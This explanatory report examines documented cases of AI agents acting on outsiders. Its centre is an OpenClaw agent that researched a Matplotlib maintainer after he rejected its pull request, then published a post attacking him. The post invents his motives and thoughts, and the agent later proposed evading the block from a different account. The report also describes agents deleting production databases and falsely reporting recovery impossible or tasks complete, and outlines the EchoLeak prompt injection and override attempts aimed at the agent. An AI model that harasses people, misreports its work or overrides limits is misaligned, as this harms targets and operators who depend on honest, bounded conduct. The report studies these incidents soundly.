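# Documented cases of AI agents provoking anger, sanctions and official responses

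## Agents that contact strangers, and how their cases are documented

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that turn its text into actions such as sending an email, publishing a web page or submitting computer code. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and can stop it. Most of what agents do affects only the operator, who asked for it. But an agent with an email account can write to anyone with a public address, and since late 2025 some of the people affected have responded with anger, bans, new rules and official complaints. The two best-known cases are an agent's published attack on a volunteer who works on Matplotlib, a plotting library, and the hundreds of thank-you emails that agents in the AI Village project sent to people who did not want them.

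Here, "escalation" means any response that goes beyond ignoring a message or declining a request, such as public denunciation, a formal complaint, a ban, a new rule, or legal or government action. The term does not imply that either side was right, since an escalation can be a measured response or an overreaction.

A case counts as documented when others can check the record of what a particular agent did to outsiders and how particular people responded. This definition excludes some famous failures. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. The case is excluded because the agent wrote to nobody and damaged the systems of the firm it was working for, rather than doing something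 to outsiders.

### From a timer to a stranger's inbox

OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is free software that runs an agent continuously on the operator's machine, using a model from whichever company the operator chooses. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for two weeks, invited twenty researchers to try to break them, and published the full log of the conversations.

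By default, OpenClaw runs the agent on a timer every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic logins). Each time, it instructs the model to read a checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software sends this instruction as the user message, where a human's request would normally go. The software skips the turn if the checklist is empty, but if the file is missing, the turn goes ahead and the model's output determines what happens. Operators can also schedule tasks for set times, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

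The model receives a set of plain-text files along with the instruction. These files serve as its memory, because a language model retains nothing between sessions by itself. They include a long-term summary, notes on the user and the tools, and SOUL.md, which sets out who the agent is and how it should behave. The model can also use software tools to search its daily logs. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions.

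The model then produces either a reply or a call to a tool. OpenClaw carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model stops calling tools. These tools let the agent act on the outside world. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents a command line, no restrictions on tool use, and email accounts that took a good deal of human help to set up. An agent with an account on GitHub, which hosts most open-source software, can also open a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then accepts or rejects the change.

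Pull requests are an unusual kind of unrequested contact because open-source projects invite strangers to send them, though with conditions. Scott Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that Matplotlib's maintainers required a human in the loop who could show that they understood the new code.

SOUL.md is one place where a person could stop an agent's message before it goes out. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starter version of the file, contains instructions for the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking questions. It also includes the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." An earlier wording was blunter: "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." In both versions, the file is the agent's own "to evolve", provided the agent tells the user about changes.

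OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* gives operators a prompt for having the agent rewrite SOUL.md with strong opinions, permission to swear, and no rule that could appear in an employee handbook. That last condition would exclude a rule about asking before emailing strangers, though the guide also advises operators to keep operating rules in a separate file and to check that the tone suits public channels. In any case, a line in SOUL.md is only part of the model's input, and the email is still sent if the output disregards that line.

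*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, also describes an approval manager that holds high-risk tool calls until a human authorises them. If the operator had switched it on, it would hold an email sent from the command line or a code submission. According to OpenClaw's *exec approvals* page, commands on the host machine run without approval prompts by default, a setting it calls "YOLO mode", unless the operator tightens the settings. In a later version, OpenClaw's developers describe an intermediate mode in which an automatic reviewer checks doubtful commands before any human does.

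A scheduled agent can email a stranger without anyone reading the message first. The operator may not hear about it afterwards either, because by default OpenClaw doesn't deliver the closing reply of a scheduled turn to anyone. The operator may still be able to find that reply in the session transcript.

The agents Shapira and colleagues observed acted less independently than the software allows. Humans started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and many acts that looked autonomous involved a person restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email. Even when instructed to act on their own, the agents tended to ask for directions. The scheduler was buggy and the models date from February 2026, so these observations are little evidence of how later agents behave. They do show that a message from an agent's account is weak evidence that the agent acted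 alone.

Moltbook is a web forum, launched in January 2026, where only AI agents are supposed to post. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registrations within weeks. At first, the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents.

### What each kind of record can establish

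After an incident, people usually dispute whether the agent acted without a human's direction, what caused the act, and how often such acts happen. The available records differ a lot in which of these questions they can settle.

| Record | Autonomy | Cause | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Strong, if they include the operator's messages | Good, though written reasoning can mislead | Only for the agents in the log |
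| Platform timestamps | A hint, from pace and hours | None | Visible acts by known accounts |
| Target's account | Inference only | Inference only | None |
| Operator's account | First-hand, from an interested party | Can supply the model's name and SOUL.md | None |
| Press reports | As good as the people the reporter reached | Rarely any | None |
| Replays | Little about the original operator | Strong, for the detail that changed | A rate within one situation |
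| Experiments | Fixed by the design | Strong, for the designed setting | A rate in the experiment, not in the world |

Logs are the best of these sources and the hardest to get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want: the prompts, the outside text the model read, its written reasoning, its tool calls, and the exact version and settings. With that material, an investigator can separate faults in the system (its training, its standing prompt) from faults in the context (a malicious web page, too many permissions) and from what the paper calls cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. Without it, the cause remains uncertain, as the paper shows with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories what happened, but not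 whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

Evidence of what an OpenClaw agent did is stored in two places, and the target has access to neither. The company behind the model may keep prompts and outputs for a time. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days. The memory files and database are on the operator's disk, where the operator can delete them and the agent can rewrite its own notes.

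Questioning the agent does not fill the gap, because any later apology or explanation is another output that needs explaining. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a practitioner's site, treats an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony". It cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 and then falsely reported that recovery was impossible. Shapira and colleagues also found agents reporting tasks as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

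A target's account is excellent evidence of what arrived and how it felt to receive it, but anything beyond that is guesswork, even if the guess is good. Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this", but had no way to check. Someone later came forward as the operator, yet in June 2026 AI Investigations still listed the deployer as not reliably identified and the agent's autonomy as disputed.

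Researchers also use replays and experiments to investigate causes. In a replay, they restart a model from a recorded point in an incident, change one detail, and see whether the behaviour changes. One rerun proves little because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so researchers need to measure how often the behaviour occurs over many runs. A rate from an experiment does not carry over to ordinary use. The twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos* were trying to make things go wrong, and a single success was enough to demonstrate a weakness. Their eleven case studies show what can happen to such agents under pressure but do not measure how often it happens.

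### Who gets reported

The known cases are a biased sample for several reasons. A maintainer with a blog readership can turn one bad encounter into international news, while someone without an audience just deletes the email. Recipients who found the message useful have no reason to complain, and those who took the agent for a human won't report an agent. Open-source projects are probably over-represented too, because their arguments happen on dated public pages, whereas outsiders can't see a quarrel by email.

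A little arithmetic shows how much this hides. The number of published cases is roughly

messages sent × share that anger the recipient × share of angry recipients who publish.

The number of published complaints doesn't show how often agents' messages provoke them, because the total number of messages is unknown. Twenty complaints could come from a thousand messages, a rate of one in fifty, which would be a scandal. They could also come from ten million messages, a rate of one in five hundred thousand, which would be negligible.

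The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites the Stanford AI Index 2026. More AI use, worse behaviour and more diligent reporting would each raise that number, and most likely all three contributed.

### The registers

On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and linked to Shambaugh's post. Many AI incident registers already existed, but the main ones had other purposes.

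*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three big general collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions of any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD's monitor gathers cases from news media and uses a definition that requires actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. AIAAIC, an independent repository, records sudden public events that cause or could cause harm. An unwanted email might qualify for one collection but not another. The paper also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely run such systems.

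The incident databases are weaker in depth than in coverage. The Matplotlib attack has an entry, whose title includes the word "allegedly" in describing the agent's publication of the post. But a report filed under it, AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), is a full copy of Shambaugh's own post, so anyone who cites both the blog and the database is citing the same witness twice. The OECD entry on PocketOS has a summary written by an AI system. According to AI Investigations, open databases hold none of the session evidence that an investigator would need, and its own three case files on agents all concern events for which nobody published a formal investigation.

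Two newer lists deal specifically with agents. One is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It has 44 entries: 18 from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (nearly all of them Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models) and two that companies shared anonymously. The list covers acts against the wishes of the agent's own user, so a stranger's anger is outside its scope. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

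The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, comes closer to what Matias wanted. Its curators require a source they have fetched and a verbatim quotation from it, and they separate real harm from laboratory demonstrations. They do not report how many agents are in use, and they warn that their counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

Mandatory reporting will not close the gap in documentation soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", meaning death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition, which New York has adopted, covers catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways.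 A hostile blog post would rarely meet either definition, and a thank-you note never would. It is also unsettled whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Depending on the answer, the AI Village emails would be one entry or several hundred.

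## The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer and the response to it

The Matplotlib case is unusually well documented in public because nearly all of it happened on GitHub or on the agent's own website, and both carry timestamps. The agent was called MJ Rathbun, after Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who described over a thousand species of crustacean. The name fits OpenClaw's lobster branding. The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, dates from 31 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), and its profile described an agent that looks through scientific and engineering projects for small things to fix. By 10 February the agent had sent code to several chemistry projects and to OpenClaw itself.

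### The pull request

Scott Shambaugh had found a possible way to speed up Matplotlib and described it in issue 31130 on the project's public task list. The issue had the label "Good first issue", which Matplotlib reserves for newcomers. He proposed replacing np.column_stack() with np.vstack().T, both from NumPy, the standard Python package for arrays of numbers.

Given the x-coordinates 1, 2, 3 and the y-coordinates 4, 5, 6, both commands produce a table with the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). The first writes the numbers to memory in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, alternating between the lists. The second copies each list whole, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the .T then swaps rows and columns without moving any numbers in memory. Copying whole lists is faster, but the replacement is only safe when the lists have matching shapes, so a programmer has to check each place in the code before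 changing it.

In pull request 31132, the agent made the change in three files and claimed a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. That figure is correct as a cut in running time; measured as speed, the new version is about 57% faster. A second test showed a smaller gain, with running time falling 24%, from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds.

Both benchmark results came from the issue, as the agent acknowledged in its commit message. Shambaugh explained on The Shamblog that he had run those benchmarks. The agent later complained that "my 36%" was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% improvement to other code had been merged, but Shambaugh had measured the 36% too.

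| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 10 February, 23:54 | Copied Matplotlib's code to its own account and, 28 seconds later, opened the pull request |
| 11 February, 00:09 | Pushed a fix for a build error |
| 01:38 | Published a blog post about the pull request |
| 05:21 | Published the attack on Shambaugh |
| 05:23 | Linked to it on the pull request, with a wrong address |
| 05:30 | Posted the comment again with a working link |
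| 05:38 | Published a second post about the dispute |
| 05:47 | Copied the code of an unrelated project |
| 06:07 | Opened a pull request there |

The build error bears on the agent's later claim that it had carefully analysed the code and changed only what was "provably safe". According to its commit message, an earlier version had also changed a fourth file, colors.py, where the arrays had different shapes, which is the case in which the replacement fails.

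Shambaugh closed the pull request, commenting that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The timestamps in the table cover only the agent's account, so they don't show when he did this. DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, puts the closure about 30 minutes before the agent's comment, and Longterm Wiki puts it 30 to 40 minutes before the post. If they are right, Shambaugh closed the pull request between about 04:40 and 04:55, after it had been open for nearly five hours. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, dates the closure to Wednesday 11 February, which is consistent with those times.

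### The first post

The attack was a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent researched Shambaugh before writing it. The second of the two posts, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the commands under the label "Research the target". One fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile, and another searched for his past work on Matplotlib. The search found at least seven performance improvements that the project had accepted from him.

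The agent used that record to accuse Shambaugh of hypocrisy. It wrote that he was "obsessed with performance" and was doing the same work he was keeping an agent from doing. The accusation has some rhetorical force but very little logic behind it. Shambaugh had turned the change down because he wanted a beginner to make it, not because it was slow or badly written, and his own record with faster code has no bearing on that. The agent mentioned the teaching purpose only to dismiss it: "This isn't about learning. This is about control."

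The agent rejected the stated reason for closing the pull request and made up another. It introduced its explanation as "what I think actually happened" but then presented it as fact. It wrote that the pull request had "threatened" Shambaugh, who had wondered, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" The agent put this thought in quotation marks, though nobody had expressed it. It called the closure "insecurity, plain and simple" and an attempt to protect a "little fiefdom".

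According to Longterm Wiki, the post also went beyond GitHub and brought in Shambaugh's personal blog and hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the agent used this material to argue that he was "better than this". A reader who doesn't know the background could take such details as a sign that the writer knew him.

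The rest of the post relied on the language of discrimination. A subheading read "When Performance Meets Prejudice", and the agent asked whether projects would let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who may contribute. Most readers have strong and well-founded views about excluding people because of who they are. The post appealed to those views on behalf of a piece of software without arguing that they apply to it. Shambaugh made this point in an interview with an actuaries' magazine (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He said that some of the damaging statements were technically true but would be bad only if their author were a person. He also thought it good that people can speak out in this way when they face discrimination.

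In his first account, Shambaugh complained that the agent had presented "hallucinated details" as truth. He was milder in the March interview, saying that not everything in the post was true but that the falsehoods did him no serious damage. Of the untrue parts, the imagined thoughts and the borrowed benchmark are easy to identify. Fact-checking would probably have done little to blunt the post, because its worst lines were guesses about Shambaugh's feelings, which no outside record can refute.

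### The second post

Seventeen minutes after the attack, the agent published *Two Hours of War*. It reads like an engineer's report on a finished task, with headings for the work done, the obstacles met and the lessons learned. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent recorded that it had written a "scathing blog post", linked to it from the closed pull request, and "made it a permanent public record". The obstacles it listed included the wrong web address in its first comment.

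The lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent explained the two hours in the title as the time it took to go from submitting the change to "a full-on public battle", but the pull request was nearly six hours old.

The next steps in the agent's text best show what reaction it expected. Rathbun planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued, keep contributing, and collect further incidents as a case for "AI contributor rights". The plan did not include asking Shambaugh why the issue was reserved for humans.

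Nine minutes later, the agent was copying the code of colorizejs, a small tool for colouring items on web pages. By 06:12 it had opened pull requests on two more projects. It then changed how its website displays dates.

In a later post, the agent proposed getting around a block with the words "Close/re-open from a different account". Longterm Wiki wrongly places this proposal in the attack post. It concerned PySCF, a quantum-chemistry project to which the agent sent its pull request at 17:28, twelve hours after the attack. The proposal is arguably worse than anything in the second post, because it was a plan to evade a decision rather than a complaint about one.

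### The reply, the apology and the lock

Shambaugh replied to the agent politely and at some length on the pull request. He wrote that people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and told it, "I will extend you grace". He explained that the project had to consider the burden of review, trust, communication and the health of the community as well as speed. He called a public accusation of prejudice a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request, and said the personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban. He held off on a ban to see how this new kind of situation would develop. He said that if the agent disagreed with a decision, it should first have left a comment asking for an explanation.

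He also asked agents to stop commenting on Matplotlib's AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating, and wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. The next section discusses who deployed this agent and how involved they were in the post.

Other maintainers backed him. Tim Hoffmann explained why the project keeps easy issues for newcomers. Jess Klymak wrote, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world."

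The agent apologised later on 11 February. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* contains a copy of the apology. "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer," the agent wrote, and called that response "personal and unfair". It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to focus on the work rather than the people. It also apologised on the pull request.

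The agent's apology had much in common with Shambaugh's reply. Shambaugh had named review burden, trust and community health, and the agent then gave "review burden, community goals, and trust" as good reasons for the maintainers' rules. It also listed asking for clarification, which he had advised, as a lesson. The apology shows that the model could produce the accepted view once someone had supplied it, but it is poor evidence of any lasting change. In a later post, which Matt Mullenweg quotes in *Misaligned PRs* (2026), the agent again presented itself as the injured party: "I will keep speaking, even when the world would rather I stay silent."

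By 12 February the pull request had more than 180 comments, and the maintainers locked it.

### Should code be judged on merit alone?

Apart from the insults, the agent's argument is reasonable. Users of a plotting library want it to be fast and don't know or care who wrote each line. A project that rejects a good change because of its author makes its product slightly worse for an unrelated reason. Many people found this convincing. Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, wrote that he "probably would have accepted the original PR", though he wondered whether anyone can license AI-written code, since it can't be copyrighted.

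The maintainers' first argument was that reviewing code takes time. To judge a pull request on its merits, someone has to read the change, check the tests and think about whether it will cause trouble later, and at Matplotlib volunteers do that. Agents have made code much faster to write but have done much less to speed up review. Following the principle "Judge the code, not the coder" would therefore take more of the maintainers' time, which is already their scarcest resource. The agent illustrated the problem when it opened two new pull requests to two new projects within 35 minutes of its second post.

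Their other answer was specific to this issue. Shambaugh wrote that he had spent longer describing the problem, the solution and the benchmarks than the change itself would have taken. He did this so that a new programmer could learn how the project works by doing an easy but real task. If an agent makes the change, new programmers can no longer use the task to learn.

Some commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers, invited readers to replace "AI" in the rule with any other group and see how it sounds. The best reply was that experienced Matplotlib maintainers shouldn't take beginner issues either. On that reading, eligibility depends on what a contributor needs from the task, and the rule would exclude Shambaugh just as it excluded the agent.

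That reply doesn't cover Matplotlib's general requirement that a human understand the new code, though. An agent working alone would have failed that requirement on any issue, whether or not it was meant for beginners, so the project does treat submissions differently depending on who or what sent them. In the rule's defense, an agent's operator can easily meet it. Hoffmann wrote that the maintainers expect "the person who runs the agent to review the code", and the operator could have read a change to three files and taken responsibility for it.

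When the maintainers discussed the speed-up further, they decided that it was too fragile, too dependent on the particular machine, and not worth the effort, so the agent's change would have been rejected on its merits as well.

John, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, saw a contradiction here, since a beginner who picked up this carefully prepared issue would have wasted their time too. John added that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the whole quarrel. Another reader, Iori, replied that a beginner would at least have got useful feedback. John's complaint about the issue is fair, because Shambaugh had advertised work that the project turned out not to want. It is weaker as a criticism of the closure, because the maintainers reached their technical verdict only afterwards, by spending the kind of time that the policy exists to save.

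### How people took sides

The agent's comment linking to the attack drew 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughs, according to Longterm Wiki, which took the figures from the pull request. Shambaugh saw more support for the agent across the internet, writing a day after his first post that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with it.

These figures are compatible because they describe different readers. People who voted on the comment could see the pull request, along with the reason for the closure and the maintainers' replies. Shambaugh noticed that support for the agent appeared mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and much less where they had linked to his account or the full discussion. His figure of a quarter is an interested party's impression, and nobody seems to have counted. Still, it runs against his interests, since he had every reason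 to find the post weak. He didn't blame the readers, because he thought the post was well made and that nobody has time to check every claim they read.

The story spread quickly. It reached the top of Hacker News, where two discussions had collected about 3,000 points and 1,500 comments by 13 February. The discussion of Shambaugh's own post had about 2,105 points, and the one about the agent's behaviour on the pull request had about 911. The Register, Fast Company and Boing Boing covered the story within two days. A week after the attack, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed readers of *Malicious AI* (2026) to Shambaugh's posts and a Wall Street Journal article.

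Some people targeted the agent itself. Commenters on the pull request told it to disregard its instructions and become a young motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. According to two readers of The Shamblog, others filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models stop responding. Shambaugh had found that chatbots often stopped partway when he asked them to research his case, and he had attributed this to the subject being sensitive. The planted text is the more likely cause, at least for Anthropic's models.

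On 13 February, speculators launched at least two cryptocurrency tokens named after the agent, one of which reached a market value of about $569,000. Longterm Wiki found nothing connecting the tokens to the agent's operator, and the agent had been closing messages about cryptocurrency as spam.

### Ars Technica's false quotations

On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published a report by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

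Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. Edwards took the blame. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that he said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's words. He also said that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves.

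A copy of the withdrawn article, *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (Edwards and Orland), supports part of this. Its long quotations from Shambaugh's reply on GitHub match the original, but the quotations it attributes to the blog are false. It also makes smaller mistakes, placing the pull request on Monday and Shambaugh's first post on Wednesday, when the timestamps show late Tuesday and Thursday.

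Ars took the article down that same Friday. Two days later, in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". He also apologised to Shambaugh. Ars later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported.

Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it. He worried that readers would think the retraction meant the attack had never happened, and wrote that some already did. Otherwise he thought the affair had gone as it should, because Ars had printed something false about him and admitted the error within days, under the names of people with reputations to lose. The more than 1,300 comments on the site's statement showed that readers knew who was responsible. They couldn't know this for MJ Rathbun's attack, because no one had yet come forward as the agent's operator.

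The episode also gave Shambaugh a second set of false statements to correct within three days. Both sets were machine-written and appeared under headlines that reached many people. Errors have since continued to appear in less visible places. For example, Longterm Wiki's entry for the agent's apology describes it as a post about learning to live with Matplotlib's design, with no relevance to AI safety.

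### What the posts asked for and what happened

Whoever was behind the agent's texts called on Shambaugh to back down and on readers to condemn the closure. If that failed, the other maintainers were to overrule him. The underlying aim was to get the code accepted, and the agent expected a permanent public record to help.

The pressure did not get the pull request reopened, and the maintainers later dropped the idea behind it. Hoffmann and Klymak, to whom the agent might have appealed, sided with their colleague Shambaugh. In the second post, the agent allowed for the possibility that Shambaugh might dig in, but not that its own conduct would draw far more attention than its complaint about the policy. Somebody later shut the agent down. Shambaugh told Weiss in March that he was more enthusiastic about volunteering than before.

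Most of the permanent record now consists of Shambaugh's version and reporting based on it, and his post drew more than twice as many points on Hacker News as the discussion of the agent's post. But he was a difficult target, as he has pointed out. He already knew that the author was an agent, so he had no reason to fear that an unhinged stranger would come to his door. He had removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and he had hours to spare that day to draft an answer. The attack was also public, which helped him. A Hacker News commenter, japhyr, pointed out that a different agent could do the same research and then write privately to a maintainer's colleagues and employer, with no crowd of developers there to read the original thread.

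The attack did persuade strangers, if Shambaugh's estimate of a quarter is anywhere near right. This didn't help the agent with Matplotlib, because the people it persuaded had mostly read only its side and had no say over the code. The few who did have a say had worked with Shambaugh and could read his reasons on the same page as the agent's link.

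## Evidence on who wrote the Matplotlib attack

If MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, the operator misjudged how people would react, and the case mostly shows that a model will write a hostile post when asked. The case is clear evidence about an agent's foresight only if the agent published the post without being told to. Shambaugh has argued on The Shamblog that the difference matters little to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is a threat whoever starts it. That view is sensible for a potential target, but anyone trying to find out what went wrong still needs to know who started the attack.

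### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator posted anonymously on the agent's website. The post shows that the writer controlled the site, but no outside source has confirmed the rest of the writer's account.

According to the extracts on The Shamblog, the operator set up an OpenClaw agent as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, away from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator also switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing, but none of these precautions protected the maintainers.

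Most of the work ran on scheduled tasks. The operator had the agent write its own reminders to check GitHub for mentions, find projects, open pull requests and answer comments. The operator also told the agent to blog frequently, and the operator read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator's direct messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

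By this account, the agent brought comments to a human, who told it to stop. This admission is embarrassing, which makes it somewhat more believable, but it also supports the claim that the operator was hardly involved.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One part of the denial literally means the opposite: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The most likely explanation is a missing "not", because the statements before and after it both contain "did not" and the operator had just claimed not to know why the agent wrote the post.

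When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator supposedly replied only "you should act more professional". The Shamblog quotes a comment in which the agent instead said the guidance was to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". In both versions, the correction came after the attack. But the agent also wrote that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

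The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh called it half-hearted. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

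### The agent's SOUL.md

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's starter version begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone.", while Rathbun's begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A model given this text before every task is probably more likely to treat a closed pull request as an insult.

"Don't stand down" is the closest thing in the file to an instruction to retaliate. The line continues with "If you're right, you're right!" and an instruction not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" the agent. It applies only when the agent is right, but it includes no advice on how to check. That condition is a poor safeguard for an agent that could invent a motive for Shambaugh and present it as fact.

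"Call things out" looks less hostile in the file than out of context. It is followed by "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", where "you" is apparently the operator, and the file also includes the phrase "charm over cruelty". The rules on brevity, jokes and swearing also suit a private chat between an assistant and its owner. But the file has no separate rules for public posts about strangers, even though this agent's job was to deal with strangers.

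Another line, "Champion Free Speech", is an instruction to support the "USA 1st ammendment". It fits the agent's later complaint that the world would rather it stayed silent, although closing a pull request doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Most people would say the attack broke the first part, so the agent wasn't simply obeying its file. The rule is also vague, and it leaves the agent to judge its own conduct during a quarrel. Rathbun's file lacks the starter version's line about asking before acting externally. It does include an instruction to work things out and then ask if stuck, but "dont ask me" weakened that instruction.

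Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and he quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". The wording is fairly tame, but the operator's decision to let the agent publish anything on the web without review was much less tame.

### Combative from the start, or changed by the agent?

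The operator may have written the file much as it stands, in which case the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. Or the agent may have gradually edited its own file until it became combative. The operator's account somewhat supports the second explanation. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

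The spelling mistakes suggest that a human wrote some of the personality file, since models rarely write "Your a" or "ammendment". Other lines sound like AI, which Shambaugh counts as evidence that the agent edited the file itself. That evidence is weak, because if the operator followed OpenClaw's personality guide and had the agent rewrite the file, it would have contained AI-written lines from the first day.

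Shambaugh noticed that the operator's post has curly apostrophes, which word processors insert, while the agent's posts have plain ones. In the copy of SOUL.md on The Shamblog, the "Don't stand down" line has curly apostrophes and all the other apostrophes are plain. That line therefore probably came from a different source than the rest, and the operator is the obvious candidate. This is weak evidence, because the agent could also have copied the line from a web page.

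The file also kept the starter version's instruction to tell the user about any changes. If the agent followed it, the operator should have had some record of when the disputed lines appeared.

AI agents do sometimes edit themselves. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a survival simulation in which 25 agents could revise their own identity profiles. In the pilot data, 27 of the 111 boundaries that agents added concerned self-deception, a far more scrupulous kind of change than the one the operator suggests. The study also distinguishes changes in self-description from changes in behaviour. Likewise, proof that the agent wrote "Don't stand down" would not prove that the line caused the attack.

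Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator supplied several lines of the agent's SOUL.md and the agent made some edits and additions, but he did not document any drift. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) nonetheless treats the drift as established. It describes an experiment in which thirteen OpenClaw agents could not edit their SOUL.md files, as a precaution against the "personality drift documented" by Shambaugh.

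### Shambaugh's three scenarios

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, regardless of how the SOUL.md came about. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent was responsible. He did not use a formal calculation to reach these estimates.

Shambaugh's best-known evidence is the activity log. Robert Lehmann, a reader who answered his call for forensic help, showed him how to extract the account's public history from GitHub. According to The Shamblog, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern makes it very unlikely that one person did everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence against a human occasionally giving orders,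 since a message takes ten seconds to send and the public log would look the same. Shambaugh accepted this when he told Weiss that someone could have steered the agent part of the time.

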